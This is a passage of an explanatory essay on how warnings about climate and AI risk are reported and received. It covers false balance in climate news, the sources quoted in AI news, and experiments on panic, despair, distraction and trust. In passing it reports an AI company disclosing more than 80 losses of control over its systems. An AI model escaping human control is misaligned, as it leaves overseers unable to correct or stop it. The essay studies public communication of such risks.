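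Disagreement among experts is also hard to convey. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, said that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought it deserved attention because of its severity. This summary is fair, but it does not include how many experts held each view. Surveys of AI researchers give a better idea, although their results change with the wording of the question. The IPCC's standard terms for likelihood would not help much, because there is no record of past catastrophes of this kind from which to estimate a probability.

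The 2026 report calls the resulting choice for governments an "evidence dilemma". One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that governments cannot always wait for perfect evidence, but that acting on too little carries its own risks. On this argument, the panel's uncertainty is a reason to think about precautions, not an excuse for doing nothing. The argument also depends on which evidence is missing. Some will exist only after years of research, but companies already hold the rest, and a disclosure law could make it public in weeks.

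### False balance in climate news

Journalists also select what to report. *Balance as Bias*, a 2004 paper by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined 636 randomly chosen articles on climate change published in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, and another 35 per cent mentioned both but emphasised the human contribution. The rest were split almost evenly between articles that presented only human causes and articles that presented only doubt about them.

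Giving both sides equal space misleads readers when most experts agree. The four newspapers made a minority view look as if half of climate scientists held it. Some of the balance in the early years was reasonable, because the IPCC did not find a human influence on the climate until 1995. After 1995, New York Times readers could find the same doubts in a news story and in a Mobil advertorial.

Later studies found that the practice declined. In 2021 Lucy McAllister, Maxwell Boykoff and colleagues examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. About 90 per cent accurately represented human responsibility for warming, and accuracy improved over the period. Several conservative newspapers were less accurate, including Canada's National Post and Britain's Daily Mail. The five countries are all rich and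 English-speaking, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

In 2019, Alexander Petersen and colleagues compared how often 386 prominent climate contrarians and 386 leading climate scientists appeared in about 100,000 online articles. The contrarians appeared in 49 per cent more articles overall, but in mainstream outlets the two groups appeared almost equally often. Even equal visibility overrepresents the contrarians, who had published much less climate research. However, the count includes articles that mention contrarians to criticise them.

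These studies measure whether newspapers got the cause of warming right, not whether they conveyed how bad the warming might be. In 2013 James Painter of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, studied how severity was covered in about 350 articles on IPCC reports and melting Arctic ice from newspapers in six countries. About four-fifths contained a message about disaster, and a similar share mentioned uncertainty. Only about a quarter explained the danger as a risk, using probabilities or a comparison with insurance. Newspaper readers were therefore hearing about disasters but learning little about how likely they were.

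### Who speaks in news about AI

Research on AI news is thinner, and the early studies found that companies dominated the coverage. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues, also at the Reuters Institute, analysed 760 British articles from 2018. Nearly 60 per cent concerned companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. In a 2019 study of 399 articles in American newspapers, Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues found that journalists discussed the benefits of AI more often than its risks, though they described the risks more specifically.

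ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 changed the tone of news coverage of AI. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins classified 671 British headlines about AI from the first five months of 2023 and found that impending danger was the most common theme, appearing in 37 per cent of them. This suggests that the press did not ignore the dangers of AI, but some of these headlines may have been about problems such as cheating in exams rather than catastrophes.

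In 2025, Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos sorted the harms described in AI news from 27 countries into six categories. Harms to society came first, followed by legal and rights-related harms, unsafe content and effects on people's thinking. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental harm. The order varied with the outlets' politics.

A low ranking does not establish that journalists understated existential risk. Fraud, deepfakes and biased software were already hurting people, and journalists mostly report what has happened. But many researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or more, and existential risk would probably rank higher than fifth if coverage reflected the size of the potential loss. Frequency of coverage is also a crude measure, since one front-page investigation can matter more than fifty short items.

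### Whether the September warnings were new

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 helps show whether the public had lacked information or overlooked it. Business Today reported that his post about Anthropic and OpenAI had more than 165 million views, and presented his account of researchers' fears as a revelation. It also reported that company leaders had been very cautious in public and were only now speaking openly. Within days, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed.

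Coxon acknowledged that he was not revealing any hidden beliefs. Newspapers around the world had reported the chief executives' 2023 statement on extinction, and anyone who searched for it before September would have found it within minutes. The evidence about the fear of extinction therefore fits public inattention much better than concealment by companies.

His resignation did add evidence that the fear was sincere. Business Today, citing the New York Times, reports that an Anthropic employee wrote in an internal chat, "Jacob took the group chat public". The remark suggests that staff recognised the private conversation he described and that outsiders had not heard it in that form.

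Views are a weak measure of attention, since the same person can be counted several times and may not have read the post. The sources in the resulting coverage were mostly current or former employees of AI companies, as in the British articles of 2018. This time their message was frightening instead of enthusiastic, but reporters still depended on them to describe the risk. A study of who was quoted before and after 8 September, and how often articles gave a probability or an independent expert's view, would show whether the coverage became better informed.

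Inattention is a weaker explanation for why newspapers left out details that were not yet public. Before September, they could not have reported OpenAI's total of more than 80 losses of control, because the company had not disclosed it. They also could not have reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, because METR had not finished its review. Journalists had neglected a general warning that was easy to find, but the specific evidence that would have helped them judge it was still inside the companies.

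## How people respond to frank warnings

Officials and executives who soften a warning often defend doing so by predicting that the full version would make the public panic, despair, neglect more immediate problems or lose trust in whoever issued it. The reported complaint that Britain's ecosystem assessment was too negative seems to rest on such a prediction. If these predictions are right, softening a warning may sometimes protect people. Researchers have tested all four predictions, but seldom with a warning from the organisation responsible for the danger.

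### Panic

The panic that officials usually fear is impulsive, selfish and uncoordinated flight. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a 2019 review, discusses the belief that emergencies cause panic alongside two other traditional beliefs, that survivors are too stunned to look after themselves and that emergencies lead to rioting and looting. Only about 15 per cent of people freeze, and the evidence for panic is weaker still. *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear Incident* reports that over 50 years of research have found panic to be very rare, and that people are much more likely to cooperate and help each other.

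In May 1977, a fire broke out at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, a crowded nightclub in Kentucky. Staff who found it tried to put it out before warning everyone in the building. Walter Bailey, an 18-year-old busboy, then interrupted a comedy act in the largest room, told the audience to leave and pointed out the exits. Smoke reached the room within minutes. The fire killed 165 people, most of them in or near that room. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied police interviews with hundreds of survivors and found little of the ruthless competition associated with panic. Police could not interview the dead, and survivors may not admit to pushing, so the crowd may have behaved worse than the interviews suggest. But Bailey's warning probably saved many lives, and an earlier one would probably have saved more.

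Expecting people to panic can be dangerous. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, a 2026 review, gives the example of responders who put more lives at risk by withholding a clear fire warning in an event hall to keep order. *Experimental Study on Panic during Simulated Fire Evacuation*, a small experiment, linked panic responses partly to not knowing what was happening.

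Research on fires is less useful for predicting hoarding or bank runs. A customer who hears that a bank may fail has good reason to withdraw her money before others do, and if enough customers do the same, the bank fails. The fall in cryptocurrency prices after the partial warnings about cryptography in December 2026 looks more like a bank run than a stampede. The risk of a run is a reason to prepare before announcing some dangers, for example by arranging emergency loans for a bank, but it does not justify keeping those dangers secret indefinitely.

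A warning about human extinction gives few people a reason to withdraw money or hoard goods. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* reports that after Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, parents at a school hockey game asked a New Jersey congressman what was going on, and churchgoers in Miami questioned their minister. A software company in Massachusetts decided to review all its risk-management systems. These are a reporter's anecdotes, not a representative sample, but the people in them asked questions and took precautions.

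### Despair

Climate communicators disagree about whether gloomy messages spur people to act or demoralise them. In the largest test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

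The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, and willingness to share a climate fact on social media. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for one real tree per completed page.

| Outcome | Best result of the 11 exercises | Result of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Up 2.3 points, from making climate change feel closer | A small rise or no clear change |
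| Support for climate policies (0–100) | Up 2.6 points, from writing a letter to a future generation | No fall on average, but a fall among people with low to moderate belief |
| Willingness to share information | Up 12.1 per cent, from the gloomy message | Up 12.1 per cent |
| Trees planted | No exercise beat the control group | Fewer trees than the control group |

The gloomy message made people more willing to pass on information, which takes a few seconds, and less willing to do tedious work to get trees planted. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that planting a few trees may have seemed futile against such a large problem. But the exercises that reduced planting took the longest, and the planting task came last, so some people may have run out of time or patience. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for the length of each exercise.

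The fall in policy support among doubters is more worrying for governments, although most participants were not doubters, and average belief was about 86 out of 100. The message was also designed to provoke negative emotions, whereas an official can publish a worrying probability without trying to frighten anyone.

The same project gives reason to distrust confident predictions about the public. In a linked study, academics and members of the public forecast how the exercises would affect American participants, and neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as "nothing will work". An official who is sure that a frank report will make people give up is making a similar forecast, usually with less evidence.

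Gentler emotional appeals have not reliably done better. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future, sometimes written as if by their own child. The letters increased concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity.

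### Neglect of present harms

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract people from harm that AI is already doing. A September 2026 column in the Los Angeles Times, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, made this case, citing job losses and environmental damage from data centres.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

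Headlines about catastrophic AI risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 people, showed no such drop. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

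Polls taken as the warnings spread also don't show a trade-off. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Concern about jobs remained widespread in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey of 2,051 American adults.

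*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that individual attitudes are only part of the distraction argument, because extinction warnings could still affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. Showing people headlines can't test for this effect, so researchers would need to compare budgets and enforcement before and after the warnings.

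### Warnings about AI in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies suggest that warnings about AI change people's minds, at least briefly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), people who read a "Doomsday" packet viewed AI's effect on society less positively afterwards and had less confidence that anyone could test AI systems for safety. Their views of how much responsibility developers and users bear barely changed. A company that warns people might therefore lose some of the public's confidence without drawing much extra blame, though the study compared the same readers before and after one session.

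Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a book event at Harvard, and their median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper.

Extinction is nevertheless an unpopular theme with campaigners who test messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death and struggle to relate to unprecedented dangers. But this method only ranks messages against each other, so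 one that comes last may still persuade people. The researchers also want to build public pressure for regulation, and the messages most useful for that are not necessarily the most informative.

The test took place in October 2025, before the Hugging Face breach gave people a concrete example. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages as they heard them. The most effective sequence began with current problems such as lost jobs, then described the breach, and ended with possible catastrophes. This suggests that the order of topics in a warning matters, and that a frank account of a recent failure may make a larger danger easier to believe.

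The September warnings reached many more people than any experiment did. In a poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Fifty-five per cent thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 to 39 per cent in a month, which is within the margin of error. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether. These answers suggest that the public has not given up.

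Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups had access to the same warnings. Conservatives may have discounted them because a Republican president favoured rapid AI development, but the poll does not establish the reason.

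### Trust

Frightening warnings may also seem less credible. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* compared a fearful article about AI's existential risk with a hopeful one and a mixture of the two. The fearful article raised readers' estimates of the risk the most, but they found it less credible, which offset some of its effect.

Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will have the same effect. In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 participants read short texts containing a statistic about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

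Average trust in a number was 4.5 out of 7 when it was given as a plain estimate, 4.3 when it came with a range and 3.5 when it came with a vague statement of uncertainty. Across four experiments with 4,249 people, ranges slightly reduced trust in the numbers and had almost no effect on trust in their source, while vague statements reduced both by more. The researchers then tested a range in a live BBC News article on unemployment and found no significant loss of trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist among the 1,531 readers who answered questions. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found similar results for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023).

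The dam's owner would therefore probably lose less trust by publishing "2 to 20 per cent" than by saying that the risk is uncertain. But these experiments tested statements about present or past facts, mostly with fairly narrow ranges, not about the chance of a future disaster. Older studies of government estimates of environmental health risks gave more mixed results, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. In a reanalysis of several of them, 25 to 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8 to 20 per cent took it as the opposite.

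Experiments on "stealing thunder", in which an organisation reveals its own bad news before somebody else does, more closely resemble the choice AI companies face. In *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure*, 180 Dutch participants trusted a brand more and were more willing to buy from it when it disclosed a negative incident itself than when a third party did, though the benefit depended on the type of crisis. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that disclosure helped some companies considerably but made no difference to those with a good reputation. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), it worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. Many people already suspect AI companies of issuing warnings as marketing, so disclosure might help these companies less.

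People in these studies usually read one message and answered questions soon afterwards, so the results do not show what they would believe or do months later. Most of the studies measured stated attitudes, and the tree-planting task showed that behaviour can move in the opposite direction. The experiments on self-disclosure concerned ordinary corporate crises, and the AI studies did not test how people respond when a developer warns about its own system or a government admits that it is unprepared.

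The experiments on self-disclosure also compare it with exposure, whereas a company with a secret hopes to avoid both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting a fault lowers public trust in a company by 10 points and getting caught lowers it by 30. Silence then loses the company less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below one in three, as it may well be for an incident inside its own network.
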